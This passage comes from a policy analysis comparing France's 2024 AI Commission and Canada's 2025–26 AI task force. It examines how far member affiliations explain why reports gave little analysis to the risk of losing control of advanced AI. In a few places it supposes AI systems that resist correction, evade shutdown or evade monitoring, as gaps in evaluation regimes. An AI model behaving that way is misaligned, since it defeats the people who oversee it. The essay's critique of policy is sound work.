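The commission also published a chart of its members' and rapporteurs' expertise under five headings: sovereignty and competitiveness; education, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international work. No heading covers the safety of advanced systems, and none of the 15 members was known mainly for research on it. LeCun, however, knew the arguments about loss of control well and had spent much of 2023 publicly rejecting them. Julia had published a book in 2019, *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). Ministers could have known both men's views before appointing them, so it is at least plausible that the choice of members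 influenced the commission's position on the risk.

### What the commission wrote about losing control

The first half of the report consists of 12 questions that a worried citizen might ask. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission answers no to the second, "Should we be afraid of AI?", but advises vigilance. It argues mainly from history. People once feared, wrongly, that the speed of trains would blind passengers. They had more reason to fear railway tunnels and electrocution, and governments dealt with the dangers that turned out to be real. The commission wants the same proportionate response to AI.

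The comparison works well for a chatbot that invents legal cases, one of the commission's own examples, but it offers little guidance about loss of control. In precedents such as railways, the operator could always stop the machine, whereas the operator of an AI system might be unable to switch it off.

Near the end of the same section, the commission writes that no AI can yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" threaten humanity's existence. It calls such prospects hypothetical and says they may never materialise and cannot be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". But it adds that they call for vigilance, and that France must therefore be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and spot new risks early.

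The commission accepts that the prospect is a reason to act and names a sensible first step, so it does not simply dismiss the risk. But the section does not describe how a system might come to resist correction, what evidence existed in early 2024 for or against that happening, or which abilities an evaluator should look for.

A table in the section sorts risks into imperfections, malicious uses and systemic risks. It lists "critical emergent behavior" as a systemic risk, alongside electricity use and disruption of the labour market. The commission does not define the phrase, which presumably refers to dangerous, unplanned abilities that appear in a model. Varoquaux kept the item when he condensed the table to 14 risks for his Shanghai talk. He then gave separate slides to misinformation, privacy, bias, the environmental footprint and the concentration of power, and went on to his recommendations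 without returning to emergent behavior.

The twelfth question is "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?", and the commission answers yes. It expects machines to overtake people gradually, in a growing number of areas, writing that "superiority will not be sudden". It also expects personal assistants to help with every task by the end of the decade.

The next page describes two futures. In the good one, AI reduces inequality, improves work and speeds up science. In the bad one, information bubbles weaken democracy, workers find themselves out of place, and a few companies or countries hold the most advanced technology. All of these harms could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their owners told them, and the page doesn't discuss how people would supervise machines more capable than themselves.

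The two sections are in tension. In the first, the commission sets existential threats aside partly because no AI yet surpasses people in everything. In the second, it predicts that machines will surpass people in many things, but does not reconsider whether its earlier reassurance still holds. "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity" was a safe claim in March 2024, but the word "today's" limits it, so it offers little reassurance about the systems the commission expected by 2030.

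The commission comes closest to filling this gap when it argues that change will be gradual. This is a reasonable case for optimism, because if AI's abilities grow slowly, people should see early failures and have time to correct them. However, gradual change could also lead to passive loss of control, as people hand over one decision after another. The commission does not consider this possibility, which could arise in a future with an assistant in every task.

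The report scores 1 on the treatment scale because it names the risk and sets it aside. A 3 requires an analysis of the risk, which is missing, and an explicit tie to a recommendation. One could still argue for a 3 because the commission links the extreme prospects to evaluation and recommendation 24 asks for an evaluation ecosystem. But the chapter behind that recommendation justifies evaluation by pointing to invented facts, sexist results, leaked personal data and illegal images. It mentions chatbots that threaten their users only as a fault in output, and an evaluator could follow it closely without testing whether a model would evade shutdown.

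### Twenty-five recommendations and €27 billion

The commission gave each of its 25 recommendations a cost and a lead ministry. In the English version of the list, numbers 18 and 19 are the same recommendation, on attracting talent. The missing one must be the "AI exception", a plan to free public researchers from red tape and pay them more, because the commission proposes it elsewhere but it is absent from the list. Both recommendations concern talent, so the error does not affect the score.

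| Group | Recommendations | Number | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly competitiveness | University and creative training, AI in public services, hospitals and schools, investment, chips, computing centres, talent, research, adoption in business and culture | 12 | €26.7 billion |
| Borderline | Open models, retraining of workers, access to personal data, access to cultural data | 4 | €0.25 billion |
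| Other | Public debate, research on jobs, social dialogue, environment, transparency about training data, global governance, national governance, evaluation, competition | 9 | €0.44 billion |

Competitiveness accounts for 12 of the 25 recommendations, or 48%, and for 64% if borderline cases are included. The plan looks fairly balanced by number of recommendations but not by budget, because the 12 clear cases take about 97% of the money. The commission would spend €7.7 billion on a European semiconductor industry, roughly 500 times the €15 million it would spend on evaluating AI systems.

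Part of that gap has an innocent explanation, since chip factories are expensive everywhere, while a team of evaluators mostly needs salaries and some computing time. The commission also wanted private bodies to do some of the evaluation, and not all of that work would appear in a public budget. Still, €15 million over five years is €3 million a year for a task the commission had called essential and spread across the whole economy.

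The chairs' emphasis was similar. OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024) records a hearing before parliament's office for science and technology two weeks after publication. Bouverot picked out seven recommendations as especially important, covering public awareness and training, the investment fund, computing power, personal data, culture, public research, and a diplomatic initiative on global governance. Evaluation was not among them, but she said that France had noticed the dangers of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI, and described those dangers as mainly societal and environmental.

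Aghion defined the fear of AI as a fear of mass unemployment and of power and wealth in few hands. The commission did its original research on these same subjects. It used data on French companies to show that those adopting AI had, on balance, created jobs, and it estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to annual output after ten years. Aghion, a professor who studies economic growth, co-chaired the commission, and it analyzed growth and employment most carefully. This fits the idea that chairs shape the agenda.

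The politicians at the hearing did not press the commission's chairs about losing control of AI either. The first three questioners asked about public and private investment, payment for data, doctors' supervision of medical AI, the protection of artists, and whether €25 billion would be enough to compete with the American technology giants. None of them worked for an AI developer. If elected representatives with no stake in the industry shared the commission's priorities, the commission members' jobs can hardly be the only reason for those priorities.

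### Testing Pause IA's counter-report

Pause IA based its case on the commission's membership, a table of risks, and claims about conflicts of interest. Several of its points are consistent with the French report, though they do not all support the same conclusion.

The commission did misreport the best-known warning in the field. It wrote that 60 experts and celebrities had signed a declaration in spring 2023 about the risk of extinction "caused by out-of-control AI". That describes the one-sentence statement of May 2023, but the footnote cites an open letter of 22 March in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Both had far more than 60 signatories. The commission also added the idea of AI being out of control, which is not in the May statement.

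The confusion matters because the heads of the three leading developers signed only the May statement. A reader who followed the footnote would find a demand for a pause, which is easy to see as the view of outsiders, and would miss that the leading developers had endorsed the warning. Fifteen members and 15 rapporteurs checked the text, so the error suggests that none of them cared much about the passage, not that anyone was protecting a company.

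Pause IA also said the commission gave loss of control a single sentence, which understates the attention it paid to extreme risks. At least eight sentences in the commission's summary and its section on fear deal with extinction or existential threats, and the risk table includes "critical emergent behavior". But only one of those sentences, the inaccurate description of the May statement, refers to AI being out of control. Pause IA would have had a stronger case if it had said that the commission mentioned the risk repeatedly but never explained it.

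The comparison with other documents is the weakest part of the counter-report. Pause IA compared the French text with publications that were not reports by national commissions. A scientific assessment such as the International AI Safety Report is meant to catalogue risks, so it would look thorough beside any industrial plan, no matter who wrote the plan. Isolating the effect of membership would require comparing commissions with similar tasks but different members.

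The mandate also limits how much the commission's membership can explain. The commission says it wrote the report with its mandate in mind. But it also says it "freely defined its program of work", and it chose to write about art, the environment and a possible financial bubble. It could also have added five pages on losing control of AI. The mandate explains why most of the report is about growth, but it doesn't explain as well why the short passage on extreme risk is so superficial.

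The commission answered the charge of bias by pointing to its members' expertise and the range of people it had heard. It says that the government appointed all members in a personal capacity, and that open, adversarial discussion among them kept the work objective. According to OPECST's record, Bouverot also stressed that the commission had heard more than 600 people and that about 7,000 had taken part in an online survey. Expertise is a weak answer to concerns about conflicts of interest, since experts can have them too. The commission's statement on independence mentions only independence from the executive and the legislature, not from companies, and the chapter on method contains no declaration of interests.

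The consultation did not settle public concern either. The commission cited an international poll in which 68% of French respondents supported a pause in AI development. It presented the figure as a sign of fear, next to a cartoon from 1900 about the dangers of electricity, and did not discuss whether the respondents might be right.

### Mistral, open models and the AI Act

The conflict-of-interest claim is easiest to examine for Mistral, because two of the 15 members had a stake in it and the commission was working during a political fight that directly affected the company. In autumn 2023 the EU was completing its AI Act, the first broad law on AI in Europe. Negotiators disagreed over whether to impose binding obligations on developers of foundation models, the large general systems that other products are built on.

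Mensch argued that the law should regulate products and uses, not the underlying models. O, France's digital minister until 2022, also campaigned against strict rules for models, saying they would hold back European companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules. The final compromise in December kept legal duties for general-purpose models and set heavier ones, including safety testing, for the most powerful.

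The commission was two months into its work when France took that position. In its report, published three months after the compromise, it defended the government as having tried to reconcile "protection and innovation" in the negotiations. It also said that at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, France had emphasised AI's benefits while others concentrated on existential risk. These passages match what ministers were already saying. They could reflect industry influence on the commission, but they could equally reflect industry influence on ministers, or a government that simply held this view and chose advisers who shared it.

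Several recommendations would have helped Mistral, including the €10 billion investment fund, a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France, and support for European suppliers. The commission also strongly supported open models, which anyone can download and modify. Both Mistral and Meta released such models.

The commission concludes that open models pose no significant additional risk. It considers whether they make it easier to produce biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation or fake intimate images. It finds some added danger from the last two, but points out that widely available models can already produce them and that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models.

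The only harms of open release that the commission weighs are forms of misuse. Open release raises a separate difficulty for loss of control, because a developer can withdraw or patch a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The commission notes that openness reduces control over the technology, but treats this as a problem of malicious users. One good reply to the worry about recall is that outside researchers can study an open model more closely than a closed one, which may help them find faults early. The commission makes a version of this point but never weighs the benefit against the inability to recall a model.

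That omission suited Meta and Mistral, but also people with no financial reason to favour openness, such as Varoquaux, who is best known for scikit-learn, a free software library used by data scientists worldwide. Free software has strong support among French academics and officials, many of whom see it as a way to depend less on American companies. Either financial interest or this shared outlook would have led to the same chapter.

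Other recommendations point the opposite way, because they would cost developers money. The commission wanted companies to disclose what data they train large models on, as the AI Act requires. It asked for tougher enforcement of competition law across the AI industry, which would mainly affect the largest American companies, including Google and Meta. It also proposed that anyone investing heavily in computing power reserve 1% of it for developing countries, and that a World AI Organization set binding standards for AI systems and for how auditors check them.

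A panel meant to protect its members' employers would be unlikely to have written that list. Some of the proposals were easy to endorse, though. A world organisation, for example, needs a treaty, and companies would have had seats in it. The French proposals also show that the commission's industry members did not all have the same interests. Much of the report is an argument for relying less on American technology, and employees of Google and Meta gave it their general approval.

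The commission opposed making a single authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", responsible for all enforcement of the AI Act in France. It preferred to leave enforcement to each sector's existing regulators, with shared technical support. It argued that every regulator will have to understand AI, and that a central office would discourage them from learning. This is persuasive for an AI tool in an X-ray machine, because the medical regulator knows what a reliable X-ray machine is. But no sector's regulator is a natural fit for a general-purpose model. If such a model showed signs of evading its operators' instructions, it is not obvious which regulator would be responsible for noticing.

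### The Villani report of 2018

An earlier French report, by a team without company executives, allows a comparison. In September 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani, a member of parliament and Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to propose a national AI strategy. Villani's small team included a researcher from Inria, an engineer from the defence procurement agency and staff of the National Digital Council. They published *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* in March 2018.

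Villani's report gave more space to values than the later commission's did. It devoted whole parts to ecology, inclusion and ethics, and the ethics part discussed opening the "black box" of algorithms that nobody can explain. The report also discussed autonomous weapons. But its central proposals were industrial and scientific, including better access to data, a network of research institutes, and a focus on health, transport, the environment and defence. It did not analyse the possibility that people might be unable to stop an advanced system, and would score at most 1 on the treatment scale.

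Neither the small team led by a mathematician in 2018 nor the 2024 panel of 15, with its strong business presence, analysed loss of control. This is weak evidence against the idea that executives pushed the subject out in 2024, since it had not been in the French debate to begin with. The evidence is weak because the systems that prompted the warnings of 2023 did not exist in 2018, so a mathematician could leave the question out without ignoring anything urgent. By early 2024 the question was on front pages, and leaving it unanalysed was more of a choice.

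The commission saw itself as Villani's successor. Bouverot praised the 2018 report at the hearing in parliament and said her members had spoken with him, but that France now had to move faster and spend more. The strategy that grew out of his report had committed about €3 billion of public money over eight years, while the commission wanted €5 billion a year. But Pierre Henriet, a vice-president of parliament's science office, said at a November 2024 meeting that a technological revolution had taken place in the six years since Villani and that another might come in the next six, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. If he is right, a strategy built around current systems will soon be outdated.

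### The evaluation institute, the Paris summit and after

At the end of January 2025, within a year of the report, the French government announced a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI (INESIA). It is a partnership between the national cybersecurity agency, Inria, the national metrology laboratory and a government team of digital experts, and has no separate legal existence. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it together. Its tasks include studying systemic risks to national security and testing the reliability of models.

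The arrangement is close to what the commission had recommended, which was to share expertise rather than create a powerful single office. But INESIA also has an explicit security role, whereas the commission's chapter on evaluation was about faulty output and the needs of the market. Officials added the security emphasis after the commission had finished, which shows that a government can go beyond its advisers' report without replacing the advisers. France also had an outside reason to do so, since Britain, the United States and others had set up similar institutes and were inviting partners to join a common network.

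The commission had wanted France to use the next international AI summit to found its proposed World AI Organization. Macron made Bouverot his special envoy for the summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The two earlier summits, in Britain and South Korea, had focused on safety. France called its summit the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment, work, culture and AI in the public interest. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, far more than the public funding the commission had proposed.

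No world organisation came out of it. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The commission had also suggested an international fund of about €500 million a year for AI in the public interest, and the summit launched a foundation called Current AI with an initial $400 million. Tisné, who had sat on the commission, led that effort.

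Two members of the commission thus went on to carry out its programme, and the summit had the same priorities as the report. The government organised the summit, and a former chair of the commission ran it. The complaint that the hosts had neglected the dangers came partly from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called the summit a missed opportunity and urged governments to pay more attention to the risks of powerful systems. His criticism is hard to reconcile with the claim that company executives keep loss of control off the agenda. It fits better with a difference between developers, or between France and the places where the warnings had been loudest.

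Later parliamentary hearings kept to the familiar subjects. When Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, appeared before the Assemblée nationale after the summit, the first deputy to question her asked about cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and foreign interference. In the 2025–26 session, parliament's science office held a public hearing on new developments in AI. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the opening speaker listed the harms people now talk about every day, beginning with jobs and the environment, then copyright.

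French policy writers have started to discuss control of AI in the more literal sense. *Révolution des technologies de l'intelligence artificielle à l'horizon 2035* (Barichella, June 2026) is about how to regulate AI and set limits so that people stay in control of it. Barichella wrote the study for the Institut Jacques Delors, a think tank on European affairs, and CRiP, an association of managers who run companies' computer systems. Any count of affiliations would list those managers under business, but they buy AI systems from others and have to answer for what those systems do, so they have a practical reason to want to be able to switch them off.

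## Canada: comparing members who each signed their own report

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, appointed the 28 members of the AI Strategy Task Force in September 2025 to advise on a new national strategy. Each member reported individually, and some wrote more than one report, for a total of 32. They answered to the same minister and worked to the same deadline, so differences between their reports are easier to trace to the members themselves. In contrast, the 15 members of France's commission approved a single text, which doesn't show how much each of them wanted to say about loss of control.

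A signed report can still reflect an organisation's view. Daniel Debow chairs Build Canada, a technology lobby group, and his advice appeared as a memo for the group (Hemmadi, 2025, *Build Canada’s Debow calls for no new regulations*). Readers can still tell whose view it is, which they could not do in France.

### The October sprint

Members had 30 days to consult their networks and write a memorandum of five to seven pages, a process the government called a sprint. *Carney's haste may make bad AI policy* (Patriquin, 2025) quotes one member, the cloud-computing executive Ian Rae, who was unhappy with the timetable. Another member feared that the government had already made its plan and that the task force was for show.

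The industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), gave each member one of eight themes. The table counts the members listed in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* using the same method as the main count. Build Canada and the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up accelerator, count as business because they exist to help companies grow.

| Theme | AI developer | Other business | Academia | Civil society |
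|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Adoption | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Commercialisation | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Champions and investment | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe AI and public trust | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Education and skills | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1** | **15** | **8** | **4** |

Business held 16 of the 28 seats (57%), close to its 60% share in France. But only one member (4%) worked for an AI developer, compared with 20% in France. She was Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that trains large language models.

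The wide count raises the developers' share to four members, or 14%, by adding three people. Patrick Pichette is a partner in an investment firm with a large stake in Cohere. Digital Journal listed Michael Bowling, a professor in Alberta, under Google DeepMind, whose Edmonton laboratory he had helped to run until it closed in 2023. It listed Marc Etienne Ouimette, a policy consultant, under Amazon Web Services. Business as a whole rises to at least 18 members, or 64%.

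If employees of AI developers keep loss of control out of reports, Canada's task force should have been freer to discuss it than France's commission was.

Critics objected to the roster as soon as the government announced it. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force had too little expertise in governance and regulation, and that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. This is a little different from the complaint sometimes attributed to her, that the task force leaned towards industry. She also recounts that Black scholars protested the lack of Black members, and that the government then hurriedly added a law student, Doyin Adeyemi.

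The objection to the number of industry members on the task force came from *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, an open letter to Solomon and the industry minister dated 6 November 2025. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* also noted the objection. The signatories wanted a longer deadline and a more representative task force, and they announced a boycott. Their rival People's Consultation drew 65 submissions, many about job loss, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*.

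The critics named serious harms: racism, surveillance, violence against women, the exclusion of disabled people and weaker labour rights. A task force chosen to suit the letter's signatories would probably have written more about these, but not obviously more about systems that people cannot stop. So even if the critics are right that the roster was unbalanced, the imbalance may not explain why this risk is missing.

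The government's questions are another possible cause. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official summary of the exercise, reproduces all 26. Seventeen fall under the five themes about research, adoption, commercialisation, investment and infrastructure. None of the 26 mentions loss of control. Yet one of the three security questions asked about "emerging security risks associated with AI" and how Canada could prevent future threats, and one of the safety questions asked what rules would make AI trustworthy. Members could naturally have raised the subject in answering either question.

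Lack of space is a weaker excuse, because members as a group went well past the length they were given. The 32 reports total 348 pages, an average of almost 11 each.

### What members advised about risk

ISED released the full reports as one archive of files, but this comparison relies on press accounts of them. A reporter at the technology news site BetaKit read all 348 pages and chose a few ideas from each member for *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. *Canada’s AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) covers the members' advice on regulation in more detail. Both articles could have left out a short passage on loss of control, so they are not enough to give each member a treatment score.

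Neither account attributes a warning about loss of control, misalignment or superintelligence to any of the 28 members, whether they came from the developer, other businesses, academia or civil society. The table lists the members whose reported advice came closest to the subject, or who took a position on new rules.

| Member | Affiliation | Theme | Reported advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joelle Pineau, Cohere | AI developer | Safe AI | Apply existing laws, define measurable risks, set guidelines for reporting them |
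| Mary Wells, University of Waterloo | Academia | Safe AI | "Red lines" for the worst risks, human oversight of critical AI agents, an independent monitor of government AI |
| Taylor Owen, McGill University | Academia | Safe AI | A digital safety commission, human review of consequential automated decisions |
| Doyin Adeyemi, University of Toronto | Academia | Safe AI | Bans on some uses, a chatbot safety law, a new regulator |
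| Shelly Bruce, think tank fellow | Civil society | Security | Minimum security terms for large models, compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses |
| Sam Ramadori, LawZero | Civil society | Security | An alliance of middle powers, a defence investment fund, protection of energy and data sites |
| Cari Covent, consultant | Other business | Adoption | A national system to track and investigate AI mishaps |
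| Olivier Blais, Moov AI | Other business | Adoption | A voluntary trust label for tools that leave humans in control |
| Daniel Debow, Build Canada | Other business | Adoption | No new regulation |
| Louis Têtu, Coveo | Other business | Commercialisation | National standards |
| Benjamin Bergen, business lobby | Other business | Champions | No sweeping AI rules now |

Affiliation predicts advice on regulation fairly well. Hemmadi found that industry groups preferred light regulation, while academics wanted laws soon. But everyone assigned to the themes of adoption, commercialisation and infrastructure came from business, so some of the difference may come from what the government asked each person to write about.

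The safe AI theme allows the fairest comparison because its four members were given the same three questions. Wells, Owen and Adeyemi, all from universities, each asked for a new body to oversee AI. Pineau, the only executive among them, preferred to fit AI into existing laws, with a government unit to help departments set rules for their own sectors. A financial interest would produce this pattern, but four people are far too few to prove that it did.

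It would also fit a difference in outlook, and Pineau's position is defensible. She wanted a "taxonomy of risks" limited to those that people can see and measure and that cause material harm, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Regulators can enforce rules about such harms, and courts can decide whether a company broke them. But the test favours risks that have already caused damage. A model's ability to evade monitoring might be measurable in a laboratory well before it hurts anyone, and it would be excluded because it had not yet caused material harm. A government that adopted this taxonomy could leave out loss of control without deciding that the risk was small.

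Owen's report points the other way, because he had no company to protect. He had the broadest safety brief of the academics, covering the safety of AI in general, but he seems to have left out loss of control by choice. In his *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, he chose to concentrate on what he saw as the "core imperatives of democratic governance". The harms in his summary are disinformation, fake intimate images, impersonation, stereotyping and chatbots that fail people in mental-health crises. He cites a poll in which only 1% of Canadians trusted AI to operate independently, but he uses it to argue for democratic oversight of companies. He proposes amending online-harms and privacy legislation and does not ask for a separate AI law.

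Wells came closest to discussing loss of control. She wanted human supervision of AI agents in critical work, and "red lines" where a risk was severe and poorly understood. If her full report explains that such agents might resist correction, it would score 3. But she modeled the red lines on the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems mainly by what people use them for, so she may have been more concerned about reckless use of AI than about AI that nobody can stop.

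Bergen, who led a lobby group for growing technology companies, argued for doing less. He thought it was too late for Canadian rules to influence how companies build the most advanced models, and too early to regulate applications that do not exist yet. Neither reason depends on whether the risk is real. The first is fair for a country with one sizeable developer of large models, and a middle power might sensibly leave the problem to Washington and Beijing. Bruce, a former head of Canada's electronic intelligence agency, started from the same position but suggested that Canada host the next large international meeting on AI safety and security, and create a secretariat for it.

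When members did write about control, they mostly meant national control. Têtu, executive chairman of the software company Coveo, wanted shared Canadian AI systems with a "sovereign switch", so that no foreign company or government could turn them off. Jaxson Khan, a former government adviser who read the reports, warned in BetaKit's *An insider’s take on Canada’s AI task force report* that if Canada failed to build up its industry, "we won't have control". Nobody in this debate seems to have discussed whether Canadians could turn off their own systems.

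The signed reports also make it unusually easy to see when a recommendation would benefit the member making it. *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Pichette asked the government to name Cohere, in which his firm invests, the national champion for language models and award it contracts worth more than $1 billion each. Sonia Sennik, who runs the Creative Destruction Lab, recommended that the government "supercharge" networks like hers.

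Professors did the same on a smaller scale. Bowling holds a research chair under a federal AI programme and advised expanding that programme. Gail Murphy, a vice-president of the University of British Columbia, suggested one or two new research hubs, including one in British Columbia. People tend to recommend what they know and believe in, and some will have been right. Still, members seem to have used most of their limited space on the needs of their own institutions. If so, we would expect only the member from an organisation that studies loss of control to have written about it.

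### Sam Ramadori and the security theme

LawZero is a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that develops AI intended to be safe by design. Yoshua Bengio founded it in 2025, largely because he feared that people could lose control of advanced systems. Ramadori is LawZero's co-president and executive director, so at least one member of the task force must have known the subject well.

BetaKit lists three proposals from him, which read like industrial strategy. He wanted middle powers to pool money, computing power and research as an alternative to depending on the United States or China. He also wanted a Canadian version of In-Q-Tel, the fund that invests in start-ups for American intelligence agencies, and he wanted BOREALIS, a federal bureau for defence research, to make a few "moonshot bets" on local businesses.

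Hemmadi adds that Ramadori opposed "yet another tax incentive" and argued for a push to make companies and public bodies buy and use AI. He thought Canadian business leaders needed to hear that they could lose completely to foreign competitors.

His theme may partly explain this. ISED's full title for it was "Security of the Canadian infrastructure and capacity", which suggests cyberattacks and military threats, and two of its three questions were about cybersecurity and defence. Ramadori's warning that energy and data sites are becoming military targets answers those two questions directly. But the third question was about emerging risks from AI, so he could also have written about loss of control.

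His career better explains the rest of the advice. Before LawZero he ran BrainBox AI, a Montreal start-up that a large American maker of heating and cooling equipment bought in January 2025. He told the government how hard it had been to sell to Canadian customers while he ran the company. Listing him under a safety organisation is accurate, but he wrote about procurement as a former chief executive, and the wide count would move him to the business category.

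The alliance of middle powers could also be read more charitably, as a safety proposal in itself. Countries without their own advanced laboratories have little say over how others build AI, and pooled research could give them some. It could also pay for safer systems of the kind LawZero is working on. If Ramadori made that argument in his report, a journalist listing "compelling ideas" might have kept the alliance and left out the reason for it. The full text of the report would show whether he made it.

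Whichever reading is right, Ramadori's case weakens the idea that one member who knows the safety research is enough to raise a report's score above 0. He could write his own report without anyone's agreement, and the public accounts of it still did not mention the warning.

### How the official summary handled the reports

In February 2026, ISED published its summary of the task force's reports and of a public consultation in which more than 11,300 people gave about 64,600 answers. Staff ran the material through a series of language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sorted the answers into themes. People checked the results at several stages, and ISED reports that the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. Parts of the published text come directly from the models.

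Cohere's model helped to summarise a set of reports that included one by Cohere's chief AI officer and another by an investor asking for Cohere to receive large contracts. Nothing suggests that this changed the result, and models from three other companies worked on the same material. Still, it is a connection to a developer that a count of members would miss.

The summary does not mention loss of control in its pages on the task force or the public. The omission is a little surprising in the public's case, because the government's later strategy reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The summary lists the public's worries as bias, privacy, jobs, the environment and foreign dominance. Perhaps the people who answered had other priorities, or didn't bring up loss of control because none of the 26 questions did. Perhaps they did bring it up, but their answers were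 sorted into a broader category such as "public trust". Researchers can check this in the raw answers, which ISED published.

Michael Geist, another law professor at the University of Ottawa, tested the summary by giving all 32 task-force reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), he concluded that ISED had repeatedly softened the experts' advice. The largest gap was on trust and safety. Members disagreed about whether to regulate quickly, and some warned that broad rules would hold back Canadian companies and cover technology that Canada does not control. The official summary presented trust as a goal that everyone shared.

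ChatGPT's output, *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), does not mention loss of control either. This is weak evidence that the reports lack it, because a summary of common themes would leave out one member's unusual warning, even if nobody decided to remove it. ISED had the same difficulty. It consulted outside researchers on how to find "meaningful minority opinions" in the material, but its pages on the task force consist almost entirely of what "several reports" or "many experts" recommended.

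Scassa noticed something similar in the summary of the public's views. People had asked for strict regulation, penalties and liability laws, but the conclusion discussed certification, audits and literacy programmes. She called this a "rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading anyway.

### The strategy that followed

The government published its strategy, "AI for All", which includes billions of dollars in funding, in early June 2026. Pineau said in BNN Bloomberg's *Canada’s AI strategy must turn ambition into adoption* (2026) that Canada had the talent, energy and research base to lead. Solomon writes in his foreword to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) that the strategy reflects the voices of the task force and the public.

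Some of the task force's ideas can be traced from a member's report through the summary to the strategy. The last column covers the strategy's list of headline outcomes and its first pillar, where ISED put the safety measures.

| Idea | Members | Official summary | "AI for All" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust label for AI products | Blais | Kept | A national certification programme |
| Large projects with a public aim | Agrawal, Covent | Kept | A missions programme, starting with $200 million for health |
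| Protection of children from chatbots and online harm | Owen, Adeyemi | Missing from the task-force pages | New online safety laws |
| Reporting of AI incidents | Bruce, Covent | Kept | Named as useful, with no duty to report |
| Bans or red lines | Wells, Adeyemi | Reduced to "tiered risk assessments" | Absent |
| New AI regulator | Wells, Adeyemi | Reduced to oversight and auditing tools | Absent |
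| Human supervision of critical AI agents | Wells | Mentioned in the conclusion | Absent |

Most proposals that put few obligations on companies appear in the strategy, while most that would have restricted what companies could build or sell do not. The exception is child protection, which is in the strategy even though the summary of the task force's reports left it out. This shows that ministers had other sources for their ideas. Several of the proposals in the strategy may also have been government policy before any member suggested them. The table shows where the strategy resembles the proposals, but the documents can't establish that the proposals influenced it.

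The strategy's opening chapters and its pillar on protecting Canadians score 0 on the treatment scale. The pillar's ten key actions cover privacy, online safety, elections, the government's own use of data, the safety institute, watermarks, threats from advanced systems, certification, standards and crime prevention. The action closest to loss of control is a promise to work with leading AI companies so that advanced systems do not endanger Canada's cybersecurity or national security. That could include a system acting on its own, but ISED describes no such case.

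ISED reports that half the population sees AI as a threat to humanity, but it does so in a paragraph about why Canadians are slow to adopt AI. The figure appears next to statistics on training and literacy, and ISED names low literacy and low trust as the obstacles. The figure could support a score of 1, but ISED does not consider whether the half who are worried might have a point. France's commission handled its own poll in much the same way. Pineau had similarly urged the government to "aggressively tackle" negative public feeling or risk losing investments.

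ISED also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the pioneers who show Canada's strength in research. The passage does not mention that both men signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

The strategy's 11 headline outcomes are the most convenient list for calculating the competitiveness share. Seven of them (64%) clearly concern competitiveness: students' access to AI agents, AI-related work placements, jobs from adoption, business adoption, economic growth, a supercomputer, and computing power for small firms. Free AI training for the public, the missions programme, and an alliance to secure key technologies are borderline, and including them would raise the share to 91%. Only the protection of Canadians from AI risks and online harms clearly falls outside.

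The lower figure is very close to the 65% of the government's original questions that fell under competitive themes. The match is partly luck, since there are so few items. Still, the strategy has a similar balance to the questions that came before it, as one would expect if the mandate mattered more than the members.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute did better than the score suggests. The government set it up in November 2024 with $50 million over five years, and the strategy promises $50 million to expand it, which would double its funding if all of that is new money. Its tasks are to track emerging risks, carry out technical research and publish open evaluations of AI models. That work could well include testing whether a model evades oversight, but ISED does not ask for this, so the funding earns no points on the scale.

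The $50 million is small compared with the rest of the plan. A programme to help artists use AI receives the same amount, and the first health projects receive four times as much. Patriquin reported that the government had already committed $240 million to buy computing power for Cohere alone. As in France, hardware prices explain part of the difference.

### Bengio's council and the hearings in Parliament

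The government had heard the warning about loss of control long before the sprint. Canada has had a standing Advisory Council on AI since May 2019, and Bengio was one of its first co-chairs. The council's working groups published reports on making money from Canadian AI and improving public understanding of it. Loss of control was not a main theme of either. Bengio's membership explains little about this, because he began to warn publicly about the risk only in 2023, when most of this work was finished. Classifying members by profession would put him down as an academic in both 2019 and 2023, even though his views had changed greatly.

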